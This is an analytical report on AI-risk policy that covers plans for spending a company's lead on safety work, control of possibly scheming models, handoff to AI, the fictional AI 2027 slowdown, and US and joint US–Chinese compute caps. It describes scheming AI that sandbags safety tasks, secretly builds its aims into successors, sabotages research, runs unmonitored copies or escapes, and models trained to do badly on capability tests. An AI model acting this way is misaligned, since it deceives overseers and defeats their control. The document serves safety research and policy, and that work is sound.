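Anthropic's six-week delay would use only part of its lead. Some safety researchers want the leading company to use most of its lead for safety work, at the point when AI systems become able to take over AI research. How much safer that makes AI depends on how long the lead is, when the company uses it and how much of the work AI systems can do.

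### Plans A to D

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research sorts possible futures by political will, meaning how much governments and companies would give up for safety. With less political will, there is less time for safety work.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Several governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
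| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | Almost none |

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* depicts Plan A. In it, American and Chinese government action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under Plan D, the leading company races ahead, and a few employees do what they can for safety with a small share of its computing power. *Ten people on the inside* recommends that researchers prepare for such situations now by developing low-budget safety techniques. Greenblatt also describes a Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes an effort on safety.

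Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. Plans C and D fall between these, and D is riskier than C because it has less time and fewer people. These estimates are one researcher's judgments, with no track record to check them against.

Greenblatt nevertheless thinks people should work mainly on Plans C and D, partly because of how likely he considers each future. If a future like Plan D is 40 percent likely and one like Plan A is 5 percent likely, cutting takeover risk by ten percentage points under Plan D would lower the overall risk by four points, while the same cut under Plan A would lower it by half a point.

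Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project later wrote what they call a very rough draft of a roadmap for Plan C. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of their work, they consider a takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows the plan. They recommend the plan only for a company with no better option, and they expect real companies to behave less sensibly.

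### What the company would do, and in what order

Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap assumes a lead of 1 to 12 months and executives who would slow down for several months to avoid an AI takeover. It would also suit a US government that wanted to regulate its companies as strictly as it could without losing to China.

The first phase, preparation, is already under way. It ends when AI makes the company's research labor three times as productive, or can do nearly everything a fairly senior research engineer did in early 2025. Anthropic recently said it had met its own, differently worded threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research, so its preparation phase may be nearly over.

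The company then keeps building stronger models and uses them for safety research. From this point it has to assume that a model might be scheming, which means hiding its real aims and behaving well to avoid getting caught. It therefore relies on what researchers call control, which means monitoring, restricted access and other measures that should prevent a disaster even if the AI tries to cause one.

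Greenblatt and Larsen worry most about an AI that secretly builds its own aims into the next model. Next, they worry about an AI sabotaging safety research or gaining political influence inside the company. They rank escape lower because an escaped AI would leave behind most of the computing power it could use. Several of these threats become much worse if an AI runs unmonitored copies of itself on the company's own chips, so preventing that is an early priority.

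Control only contains a scheming model. To learn how to prevent scheming, researchers would build models that scheme, or resemble schemers in some way, and test remedies on them. A remedy that works on an artificial schemer might fail on a real one. Greenblatt and Larsen would therefore prefer to study models that became schemers naturally, but such models would try to avoid detection.

Other staff would work on getting useful safety research out of the models. AI tends to be worse at work that people find hard to grade, which includes much of safety research. People can check a program by running tests, but an argument about how a future AI will behave can sound convincing and still be wrong. One proposed exercise is to have a model rediscover results that safety researchers have reached but not published, so that people can check its work against answers it hasn't seen.

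The pause comes when a model is capable enough to run both AI research and safety research without people, whether or not anyone can trust it. The company stops increasing the model's general capabilities and uses its lead to make the model trustworthy. Anthropic has described a procedure that could fill much of this time. Staff audit the model by several methods at once. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the likely cause, rewind the later stages of training to a point before the problem, and try again. If each round took three weeks, a six-month pause would allow eight rounds and a two-month pause only two.

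The company would also use AI throughout to gain more time. For example, it could develop ways to verify an international agreement, or demonstrate AI's dangerous abilities to officials who doubt them. If this worked, the company might move from Plan C to Plan B or even Plan A.

### Handing safety research to AI

Plan C ends with a handoff, after which AI systems do nearly all the work of building and aligning their successors, deal with threats from rival projects and make the strategic decisions. *Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) distinguishes letting AI make the decisions from trusting it. In principle, people could let AI decide everything while watching it so closely that it couldn't seize power. Kokotajlo finds this hard to imagine in practice, so a company that hands over the decisions will probably have to trust the AI too.

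The usual argument for taking this risk is that people are too slow. *diagram early handoff improve conceptual reasoning*, a post that condenses Greenblatt's reasoning, describes a scenario in which a rival is three months from runaway AI progress and the leader first needs 25 to 125 years' worth of research. To finish in time, the leader would have to work 100 to 500 times as fast as people do now. If people must understand and check each result, the speed-up might be only tenfold, which would yield two and a half years of research in three months. But the size of the workload is a guess, and if a few years of research would be enough, the company could keep people in charge.

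Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* sets out several requirements for a safe handoff. The AI must not be scheming. It must do honest, competent work even when nobody can check its answers, and it must accept correction from the people or institution it answers to. It also needs good enough judgment to make each successor more trustworthy than the last. An AI with that judgment can start out imperfect and improve, but without it, small faults may grow as each generation trains the next.

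Redwood Research suggests aiming for AI that matches the best human safety researchers in ability and judgment, and handing off to it soon after a model does. A much smarter model would be harder to oversee and more likely to scheme. It wouldn't save much time either, because people would still need at least a few months to make the handoff safe, whether the AI then worked 20 or 500 times as fast as they do.

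If the handoff starts well, Greenblatt thinks the AI has perhaps a better than 90 percent chance of managing the remaining risks with about one month of lead left. This is compatible with the pessimistic view of Plan C as a whole. If takeover is more likely than not under Plan C, and a well-started handoff succeeds 90 percent of the time, the company gets a good start in fewer than 56 percent of cases. Most of the danger therefore lies in the months before the handoff, which is the period the lead would extend.

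### A worked example: the slowdown ending of "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, has two endings. In one, an American company keeps racing and misaligned AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down. Both endings are fiction, written to think through the consequences of each choice. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't recommend everything in the slowdown ending, and they concede in a passage quoted in *AI 202X* that that ending relies on optimistic technical assumptions.

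The fictional company OpenBrain is two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Its best model, Agent-4, does most of its research. The safety team finds that Agent-4 gets better at some safety tasks when researchers add random noise to its workings, as if it had been doing those tasks badly on purpose. Other tests suggest it often thinks about deception. None of this is proof, and executives point out that DeepCent is close behind. After a leak to the press, a committee of company leaders and government officials votes six to four to slow down.

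OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate. It brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies about their past work and catch them contradicting one another. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down, goes back to an older model and trains a new one, Safer-1, that reasons in readable English. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can see what it is planning. Researchers use it to test training methods until they produce Safer-2, which is readable and aligned.

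| Date | OpenBrain's best model in use | Speed-up of AI research | Position against DeepCent |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 70 times | Two months ahead |
| November 2027 | Safer-1 | 20 times | Lead shrinking |
| December 2027 | Safer-1 | 20 times | About level |
| January 2028 | Safer-2 | Not given | Slowly pulling ahead |
| February 2028 | Safer-3 | 200 times | Ahead of DeepCent's 150 times |

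OpenBrain's lead runs out before it has an aligned model. It recovers because in November the president uses emergency powers to shut down the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent, five times DeepCent's share. The story therefore starts as Plan C and turns into something like Plan B, with the government supplying time the company lacked.

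About three months pass between the vote and the first aligned model. If OpenBrain also reserved a month for a handoff, it would need a lead of about four months, well within Greenblatt's range for Plan C. But hundreds of researchers join the project during that time, and OpenBrain has its rivals' chips for the last part of the work. Without those researchers and chips, it would probably need longer.

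Safer-1 is the model people understand best, but even after the vote OpenBrain can't stay with it for long, because DeepCent is still advancing. DeepCent suspects that its own AI is misaligned too, but it would fall further behind if it stopped to find out. It settles for an alignment method that takes few resources and hopes it works, so OpenBrain's caution makes only OpenBrain's own models safer.

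A rival might also respond to falling behind by going to war. In the scenario, China considers this when it sees that the United States will pull ahead for good. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* raises the possibility that a country expecting to get superintelligence three months late might attack American data centers, or might become willing to make a deal. A company that spends its lead on safety keeps the race close for longer, which could make the rival less desperate but also less interested in a deal.

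Domestic competition would have made OpenBrain's position much harder. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two strong American companies each trail OpenBrain by only a month. This is closer to the situation of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose public models have recently been weeks apart. A company with a one-month lead that kept a month in reserve for the handoff would have no time left for a pause.

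### Spending the lead early or late

The main argument for waiting is that stronger AI gets more safety work done per month. In one of his estimates, Greenblatt assumes that safety research speeds up less than AI research as a whole, according to

safety speed-up = (AI research speed-up)^0.6

When AI speeds up research labor threefold, a one-month pause produces as much safety work as humans would do in about 1.9 months without AI. At a fifteenfold speed-up, it produces 5.1 months' worth. A company that could pause for six months would get about 12 months of work if it paused at the threefold speed-up and 30 if it waited for the fifteenfold one. Stronger models also exhibit more of the problems researchers need to solve, and a remedy developed on a weak model may not work on a stronger one.

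Using part of the lead early can still be worthwhile if it makes the later months more productive. If the company uses two of its six months at the threefold level and four at the fifteenfold level, it gets about 24 months of work. To match a company that waited, it would need the early months to make the later ones 31 percent more productive. Practice might achieve that, since a company that had never run a large safety audit could easily lose a month of a six-month pause to broken tools and arguments about what counts as a failure.

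Security is probably the best reason to act early. Securing a company's systems takes time, and if a rival steals the model just before the pause, most of the lead disappears. Where security is bad, slowing down early may barely shrink the lead, because China would slow down too if it advanced mostly by taking American models and methods. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest that in this case American companies might move at the pace China would have managed on its own.

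*Planning for extreme AI risks* recommends a compromise for an imaginary AI company, Magma. Until AI makes Magma's research about three times faster, the company should scale up quickly and spend most of its safety resources on preparation. It should raise awareness of the risks, get ready to use AI for safety research and build extreme security. It should choose between further scaling, a coordinated pause and giving up its own AI development only after reaching that speedup.

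Most of this preparation requires staff and computing power but little interruption to training, so it uses up less of the company's lead than a pause would. This makes a mixed approach more attractive than it seems when the choice is only between spending the lead early or late. Anthropic did something similar in 2026 when it moved engineers to security and safeguards while continuing to release models.

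Waiting to pause is also risky, because the company must run increasingly capable and possibly scheming models before it pauses. Greenblatt and Larsen would accept some of this risk to have more time at the end. They would pause sooner if the company doubted that it could control the next model, or if its lead were long enough for two pauses. They think a lead that long is unlikely under Plan C.

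### Whether a company would get the timing right

These plans assume that executives know how large their lead is, but they can't see their rivals' unreleased models. A company that plans a five-month pause when its lead is four months may not learn of its mistake until a rival releases a better model.

Greenblatt and Larsen want the company to revise the length of the pause as evidence arrives. Signs of scheming would favor a longer pause, and signs of a strong competitor a shorter one. The company could also plan around the low end of its estimate, but if the estimate ranges from one to 12 months, the low end leaves no time for a pause. Redwood Research adds that AI could gain more time after the handoff, for example by helping to coordinate with other countries or by giving rivals better safety methods.

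Greenblatt and Larsen also consider what happens if the company lets itself be overtaken. It could put everything into safety research and offer the results to whoever takes the lead, and its sacrifice would show governments that it meant its warnings. But the new leader might be unwilling or unable to use the research. They note that this doubt is also convenient for a company that wants to stay ahead. They think executives are very unlikely to choose this course, though it may look right in hindsight.

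Executives might also fail to recognize when to pause. The threshold is when AI can do all the necessary safety research, and nobody knows how capable it must be to do that. Larsen's 80 percent range for how much AI would be speeding up research labor by then is five to 100 times. A model may be excellent at programming long before it can be trusted with an argument that nobody can check. A scheming model could also hide how capable it is.

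The company can reduce this uncertainty by measuring safety research ability directly, with some tests kept out of training. It could also set the trigger low, at five times, the bottom of Larsen's range. Pausing there would probably be too early and would mean giving up some AI help, but the company would be less likely to pass the threshold unnoticed. Better measurements don't help much unless the company has decided beforehand which results would make it stop. In the "AI 2027" scenario, tests pick up warning signs about Agent-4, but executives can dismiss each one as an ordinary oddity.

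The hardest problem may be the temptation to delay for one more month. Before the pause, the company can expect another month of scaling to bring better AI helpers and a stronger product. During the pause, another month of tests always seems safer than trusting the AI with the research. *diagram early handoff improve conceptual reasoning* describes how one delay can lead to another. If the AI has to complete 30 years of research before a rival catches up in three months, it must work 120 times as fast as people do. If the company hesitates for a month, the required speed rises to 180 times. The company may need a stronger model to reach that speed, and if training one takes another month, the required speed rises to 360 times. Each new model is also more likely to scheme than the one the company was afraid to trust.

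Redwood Research expects companies to lean towards this mistake, because handing control to AI sounds more frightening than building a stronger AI and keeping people nominally in charge. It recommends handing over control by default once AI is near the minimum level of capability needed. This guards against endless scaling, but it could push a company to trust an AI before the evidence supports it. The argument for an early handoff also leaves out some of the value of delay. During an extra month, governments might reach an agreement or the rival might suffer a setback, and a failed handoff would rule out both.

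A reasonable rule is to extend the pause as long as another month reduces the risk of a disastrous handoff by more than it increases the risk from being overtaken by a rival. If a month lowers the handoff risk from 30 to 25 percent and adds two points of risk from being overtaken, the company should wait. If the next month would bring the same five-point reduction but add six points, the company should end the pause. However, the executives would be guessing at both numbers, and their company would earn more if their guesses favored ending the pause. Outside evaluators like those Anthropic now works with could at least publish their own estimates before the company decides.

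## Proposals for compute caps in the United States alone

A federal cap would bind every American frontier company, leaving only foreign rivals free to catch up. In August 2026, about a week after the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, the AI Futures Project proposed rules that the US government could impose by itself. Each frontier company would have to use at least 70 percent of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for openly published safety research, leaving about 5 percent for improving capabilities.

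### How auditors would check each share, and how companies might cheat

The customer share lets companies keep earning money while it takes chips away from research. But work for customers can also help research. A company could sell model access to an outside firm that uses it to generate training data, then buy the data. It could also train its next model on logs of ordinary customers' requests. The AI Futures Project would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on anything they keep from serving customers. Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check that the recorded customer work was real. If the penalties were harsh enough, staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be sufficient.

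Auditing the safety share is harder because much research improves both safety and capabilities. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful, and a company knows far more than its regulator about what an experiment is for. The proposal addresses this by requiring companies to publish the research they do with their safety share. A company that used its share to improve capabilities would pay for all the computing power and then have to give its competitors the results. Companies could also donate their safety share to outside safety nonprofits.

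Publication could make the research less relevant, since a company won't want to use its newest methods if the published code would reveal them. The proposal would therefore start with a safety share of about 5 percent, small enough to do little harm even if companies misused all of it. Companies would publish their results and most of their code, but could withhold code that revealed a model's design. Auditors could allow further exceptions, as long as any capability gains were made public. Once the rules were producing useful safety research, the share would rise to about 25 percent.

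The AI Futures Project assumes that the compute spent on safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute spent on them directly. The effective total spent on capabilities would then be 10 percent. Under a unilateral cap, Chinese developers could also read the safety results, so half of that effort would help them too.

To see whether the shares were working, the government would measure the capabilities of each company's models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the shares accordingly. A company might train a model to do badly on these tests. To detect this, auditors could train the model further on AI research tasks and see whether its scores jumped. They could also have AI systems search the company's records for signs that it had trained the model this way.

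Raising the customer share to 100 percent would amount to a pause. The AI Futures Project suggests doing this until better rules are ready. Companies could weaken the pause by generating training data in advance, and their staff could keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently.

### A ceiling on capabilities research

In November, Larsen and Dean, who belong to the same group, replaced the two minimum shares with a single maximum for capabilities research. They estimated the effect of a 15 percent cap and gave an example of how a company might divide its computing power before and after moving to 20 percent.

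| Use of computing power | No cap | Capped |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Filters against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The columns add up to slightly less than 100 percent because of rounding. Two of the 19 percentage points for customers in the first column also count toward capabilities, because the company trains on the results. That brings the uncapped total for capabilities to 66 percent.

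To apply the cap, a company would log every job on its chips, including who started it, which code and data it used and how long it ran. It would convert its use of different chips into a common unit, then use AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the jobs. Any job that improved capabilities would count toward the cap, even if it also improved safety. This rule is stricter than the August plan and doesn't depend on whether the company publishes the research.

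Roughly every two weeks, the company would publish its totals and describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not counted as capabilities research, and an outside auditor would check the report. Larsen and Dean propose making each project's chance of selection proportional to the computing power it used. If the company had mislabeled a tenth of the computing power it reported as other work, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabeled project about 96 percent of the time. If it had mislabeled 2 percent, the chance would fall to 45 percent. The auditor would still have to recognize the mislabeled project from the company's own description.

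Larsen and Dean worry most about mislabeled work and research run on outside chips that never appear in the company's records. Both can happen without deliberate lying, because a team that stands to lose its chips will tend to judge doubtful cases in its own favor. They estimate that robust auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even under strong pressure to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all computing power, a company with a 15 percent cap might use 21 percent, and one with a 5 percent cap might use 11 percent, more than twice its limit. Very tight caps therefore need much better auditing.

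Other proposals would combine a cap with a tax or a waiting period. felipecalerof would add a progressive tax on research compute below a hard cap, to give companies a reason to stay well under it. elifland and romeo rate compute caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect later.

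### How much a compute cut slows progress

In simulations with a modified version of the AI Futures Model, the group's forecasting model, a company that loses nine-tenths of its research compute slows by a median factor of about six rather than ten, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. The simulations compare two companies at the same starting point, one with its full research compute and one with a tenth of it, and neither adds chips afterward.

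The result follows from a few relations. Let E be a model's effective training compute, which counts both the calculations that went into it and the quality of the algorithms. Let T be the computing speed available for training and S the efficiency of the software. E then grows by T × S per unit of time, so its relative growth rate is

capability growth = T × S / E

Software also improves, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find:

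software growth = R / S^β

R is research effort, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

If a cap cuts all research compute by a factor of k, training speed T falls by the same factor, and so capability growth immediately does too. But the company keeps its existing models and continues to improve its software, which partly restores the pace. The pace settles when capability's relative growth rate, T × S / E, equals that of software.

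Now compare a capped and an uncapped company when both have reached the same capability E. If the capped company is progressing N times more slowly, then T × S must be N times smaller for it. Its T is k times smaller, so its software must be k/N times as efficient. To reach the same capability with fewer chips, it has already used up more of the easy ideas, which slows its software progress by a factor of (k/N)^β. The loss of compute also cuts its research effort by a factor of r. Together these give

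N = r × (k/N)^β

N = (r × k^β)^(1/(1+β))

With k = 10, r = 4 and β = 1, the slowdown, N, is the square root of 40, or about 6.3. The capped company needs software about 1.6 times as efficient to reach the same capability. Research effort falls by less than compute because a team with a tenth of its chips can drop the least promising experiments first. If ideas never got harder to find, β would be zero and the slowdown would equal r, or 4. If ideas got harder to find extremely fast, the slowdown would approach k, or 10.

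The timing of the cut also matters somewhat in the simulations, where the median slowdown drops to a factor of about five if the cut comes two years before AI can fully automate coding. The estimated slowdown may be slightly low in general because, in the model, a company never has to restart training from scratch, which takes much longer with fewer chips.

The table uses the same formula to estimate roughly what the proposed shares would do. It starts from Larsen and Dean's example of 66 percent, keeps β at 1 and sets r to k^0.6, so r is about 4 when k is 10.

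| Share left for capabilities | Cut in compute (k) | Slowdown (N) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.3 times | 2.6 times |
| 15% | 4.4 times | 3.3 times |
| 10% (the August plan with its spillover) | 6.6 times | 4.5 times |
| 5% | 13.2 times | 7.9 times |

These slowdowns would shrink if companies kept adding chips, because a percentage cap allows more computing as a company's total grows. If total computing power tripled every year, a 15 percent share after 16 months would equal the original 66 percent share. A limit on the absolute amount would avoid this, but companies would probably resist it more, since adding chips would no longer allow them to do more research.

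*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* implies that slower compute growth matters more in the long run than a single large cut. It measures AI by its time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. In its theory, halving the growth rate of research compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. OpenAI's spending projections imply that its compute growth will slow around 2028. The paper forecasts that, as a result, AI will reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years.

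By contrast, a tenfold cut followed by growth at the old rate would eventually set progress back by the time compute takes to grow tenfold, which is about two years if compute triples every year. The theory's experimental support is limited to two families of models in which time horizons rose steadily with training compute. The theory also assumes that compute is the only bottleneck in research, so AI researchers could not cause runaway progress on existing chips. The AI Futures Model does allow AI labor to speed up research. Because these caps are mainly meant to slow runaway progress, the paper's delays of several years are a poor guide to what a cap would gain.

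### Whether China would need a year to catch up

The case for a unilateral cap depends heavily on the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up after an American halt, although the American lead is only four to eight months. Catching up would take longer than the lead because China would have no new American models and algorithms to copy. The group doesn't give a calculation for this estimate.

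A projection by scaling01 that Chinese models would take about 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview gives some independent support for a figure near a year. It assumed that American companies would keep releasing models to learn from. But if rivals keep copying existing models, the erosion model gives only about eight months of slack for a six-month lead and a half-dependent rival. A government planning a halt would be safer counting on eight or nine months than on twelve.

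The August proposal could also make copying models easier. A company that raised the share of its computing power used to serve customers from 19 to 70 percent would have almost four times as much for them, and some of those customers might be collecting outputs for a Chinese competitor. The proposal would delay stronger models, but competitors could still distill the existing ones unless companies also got better at detecting fraudulent accounts.

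A cap that only slows American companies could stay in place longer than a halt before a rival caught up. Under a 15 percent cap, American companies might move at about 30 percent of full speed. With a six-month lead and a half-dependent rival, the simple model then predicts that the lead would last 17 months instead of 12, but the time bought is still about a year. Larsen and Dean expect about the same delay from such a cap if it starts in January 2027, so the United States could use up its entire lead by keeping the cap in place until runaway AI progress begins. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up a longer-lasting arrangement.

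### Speeding up again if China comes close

The AI Futures Project's proposal would let American companies speed up again if China were about to become dominant. Speeding up would be easier after a compute cap than after a ban on new data centers, because the companies would already have the chips and could move them from serving customers back to research. Unused research ideas might also make progress unusually fast for a while.

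But the United States couldn't safely wait until its lead had disappeared. If it started again with two months left of a six-month lead, the simple model gives eight months of bought time instead of 12. It would also need to know how strong China's unreleased models were. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants American intelligence agencies to gather more information on Chinese developers and track where foreign rivals keep large numbers of chips.

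The dispute over whether Kimi K3 had caught up shows how hard it could be to decide when to end a cap. Under a cap, American companies would have had good reason to promote the more alarming view, since it would have let them resume. If officials had accepted it, they might have ended the cap several months early.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a similar arrangement for companies. A company would unilaterally stop capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if its competitors didn't follow. Irving prefers this to asking companies to promise to pause if others do, because companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence about how rivals will behave. A government would need the same kind of evidence to decide when to resume. It could reduce the ambiguity by choosing in advance which test results would count, although China might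 hold back its best models to avoid triggering a response.

The AI Futures Project also hopes that China would follow the American example. Even if it didn't at first, the United States would gain auditing experience that could help in a later agreement. These hopes are reasonable, but if they fail, the United States would rely on the plan to speed up again for protection.

### Lowering the risk from 75 to 40 percent

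The AI Futures Project illustrates the possible benefit with an example in which AI, at full speed, takes a year and a half to go from automating all coding to outperforming top human experts at almost every mental task. The chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that case is 75 percent. Regulation lowers it to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. The group chose these numbers for illustration and says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will progress and how hard alignment will be.

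The example describes a different rule from the 70 and 25 percent shares. Outside assessors estimate how much risk each company creates, and the government sets a monthly limit. In August the group considered this the ideal. Fixed compute shares gain most of their time while models are still fairly weak, whereas a risk limit could slow companies most when models are strong. It could also reward a company for withdrawing a misaligned model or using a safer but less efficient design. But assessors might be wrong or give in to pressure, and a hostile government could use their judgments to punish a company it disliked. By December, Lifland was recommending compute caps over this approach for now.

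With three frontier companies, the AI Futures Project converts the 40 percent into an average limit of about 1 percent per company per month. At exactly 1 percent, the combined risk reaches 40 percent after 17 months. If the slowdown stretched the year and a half to 30 months, the average would have to be just under 0.6 percent. Even that is far above the limits in other industries. The group notes that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

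Most of the benefit may come from giving safety research more computing power, rather than from slowing capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that can take this computing power from customers or from capabilities research. If the regulator takes it from customers and provides most of it early, the chance of catastrophe in the model falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting risk is lower. This doesn't delay any capabilities, so the country keeps its full lead. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point.

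This is almost the reverse of the August proposal, which would take computing power from capabilities research and give much of it to customers. Gan's result makes a mandatory safety share look attractive even to people who oppose slowing down. But the regulator in the model is not allowed to delay any capability past a deadline, so the result is weak evidence about a very long slowdown. The result also depends on how quickly safety research turns computing power into useful knowledge. If people must check each result before starting the next experiment, extra chips would help less and extra months more.

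### The "gift to China" objection

Many opponents think the United States shouldn't give up any of its lead. Leavy (2026) made this case two months before Larsen and Dean's proposal in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, a response to Amodei's September essay. He argues that a country can win the AI race either by providing the open-weight model everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that a slowdown would make both harder for the United States.

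China is already ahead in open-weight models. Developers downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months, which Leavy thinks gives China great influence in developing countries. He objects to rules that require models to be inspected before release and to have an owner who can withdraw them, since nobody can withdraw weights that people have downloaded. A compute cap could discourage open-weight releases without forbidding them, because a company that had to devote most of its chips to customers would have less reason to give away a model those customers could run elsewhere.

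A harder argument to answer is that if the first country to build superintelligence gained a permanent advantage, even a small chance of losing the race might outweigh the benefit of a year of safety work. Supporters of a cap reply that finishing first is worth little if the winner can't control its AI, or if China steals the model soon afterward. But slowing down the United States wouldn't make a Chinese system any safer. If China refused to slow down and then took the lead, Americans would still face the danger of misaligned AI, with less power to reduce it.

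In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper from the research organization Forethought, Parrack (2026) assumes that slowing down is good for safety and examines only its effect on national security. Parrack argues that America's main advantage is its AI computing power, which is about nine times China's and would take China years to match. A leading American company has perhaps 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. Research speed rises less than proportionally with compute, so the American company's research might be about 1.9 times as fast at the same level of capability.

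These figures give a rough idea of how tight a cap could be before American research became slower than Chinese research. If both companies start with 66 percent of their computing power on capabilities, the American company could cut its share to 19 percent and still have as much research compute as its rival. At 15 percent, its research would run at about 89 percent of the Chinese company's speed, by Parrack's conversion. The August plan's effective share of 10 percent would lower that to about 72 percent. A 20 percent cap might therefore preserve some of the American lead for a long time, although copying would still narrow it. Under the tighter caps, the American company would eventually fall behind.

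Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its chips in one project while American companies remained separate. If four American companies divided the country's computing power equally, each would have 2.25 times as much as the Chinese project. Each would need to keep about 29 percent of its computing power for capabilities work to match that project. The American advantage would also shrink if export controls failed, so a cap based on the present ratio would need regular adjustment.

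Even if the two countries' models became equally good, the United States could run many more copies. Parrack calculates that if China used half its computing power for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much computing power left as China to run AI models. If three American companies each matched the amount China used for research, the ratio would still be 15. More copies would help with most economic and military work, but they may not make up for a weaker model in hacking, since Kimi K3 never managed some attacks that the strongest American models completed repeatedly.

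Parrack's least convincing argument is that slowing down may not delay progress. OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release, and a steadier pace might have prevented some of these delays. But a cap that cut research speed to a third would cause a longer delay than that within a few months. The stronger argument is that slowing down gives American companies time to protect their models from theft.

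### The Institute for Progress's conditional alternative

IFP doesn't think the evidence yet justifies a slowdown. It accepts that AI is doing more and more of AI research and that this could be dangerous, but it is less certain that this will speed up progress much. Anthropic's tests showed a faster trend with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's showed no recent acceleration as of August. Shortages of useful training data and AI's weaker performance on work that is hard to check could also limit progress.

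The government would therefore define danger thresholds now and act only if AI crossed one. AI might cross a threshold by finding an efficient way to break a widely used encryption system, helping make an effective biological weapon at low cost, or causing a set amount of damage through misaligned behavior. The government would then encourage companies to move computing power and staff from the riskiest automated research to safety work, defenses and new uses of existing AI. IFP stresses that AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

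IFP proposes 23 preparatory measures that it thinks would be worthwhile even if automated research proved harmless. They include at least $84 million a year for CAISI, which would write guidelines for managing rapid progress. Industry and government would build a data center where outsiders could verify how the chips were being used. To test verification before any country had to rely on it, competing teams would then try to break mock agreements on small groups of chips without getting caught.

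One of IFP's criteria is that rules shouldn't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies or countries. A long cap in the United States alone would probably fail that test, so IFP wants to extend the American lead before the country needs to use it. It puts the current lead at about eight months. According to an American industry estimate that it cites, stopping Chinese distillation could add about seven months, and much tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could add several more. IFP thinks the lead could exceed two years in the best case, but that would require more than nine months from the controls, which is more than "several" usually means, or some other advantage.

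This plan avoids a slowdown that turns out to be unnecessary, but it might take effect too late. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time everyone agrees AI has fully automated coding, it may already have passed more dangerous milestones. The government might also change its mind while waiting. The group's members give median estimates of 2027 to 2030 for full coding automation, and they agree that strict limits should be in place by then. They disagree about whether to impose those limits today, but all favor starting some moderate form of pacing now, and their preferred trial is a safety share of 5 to 20 percent.

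Either approach might require a new law. The AI Futures Project believes the government could require companies to slow down with almost no preparation. A commenter on its post replied that no existing statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or capability caps. An agency that imposed a cap under an older law would invite a court challenge, and Congress might not pass a new law in time. IFP asks Congress for money, transparency rules and stronger export controls, but it doesn't ask the government or companies to commit now to following the guidelines. If AI crossed a threshold, Congress might still have to pass a law requiring companies to move their computing power.

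## Proposals for a joint US–Chinese cap

A cap on American companies alone would probably buy about a year before China caught up. A cap that also bound Chinese companies could last much longer, because neither country would fall behind the other by obeying it. Two groups have written detailed plans for such a cap. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty to halt progress toward superintelligence, for decades if necessary. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published "AI 2040: Plan A", a scenario in which AI keeps improving under joint supervision and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The two governments have agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit it.

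### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The upper threshold is a tenth of the level at which the EU's extra rules begin and a thousandth of the limit Anthony Aguirre proposed. Training DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so no developer could legally train a model on that scale. People could keep using existing models.

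To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. The agreement would forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would look for larger groups of chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections. Inspectors at the monitored sites would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need constant physical access at first, though tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips might later replace some visits.

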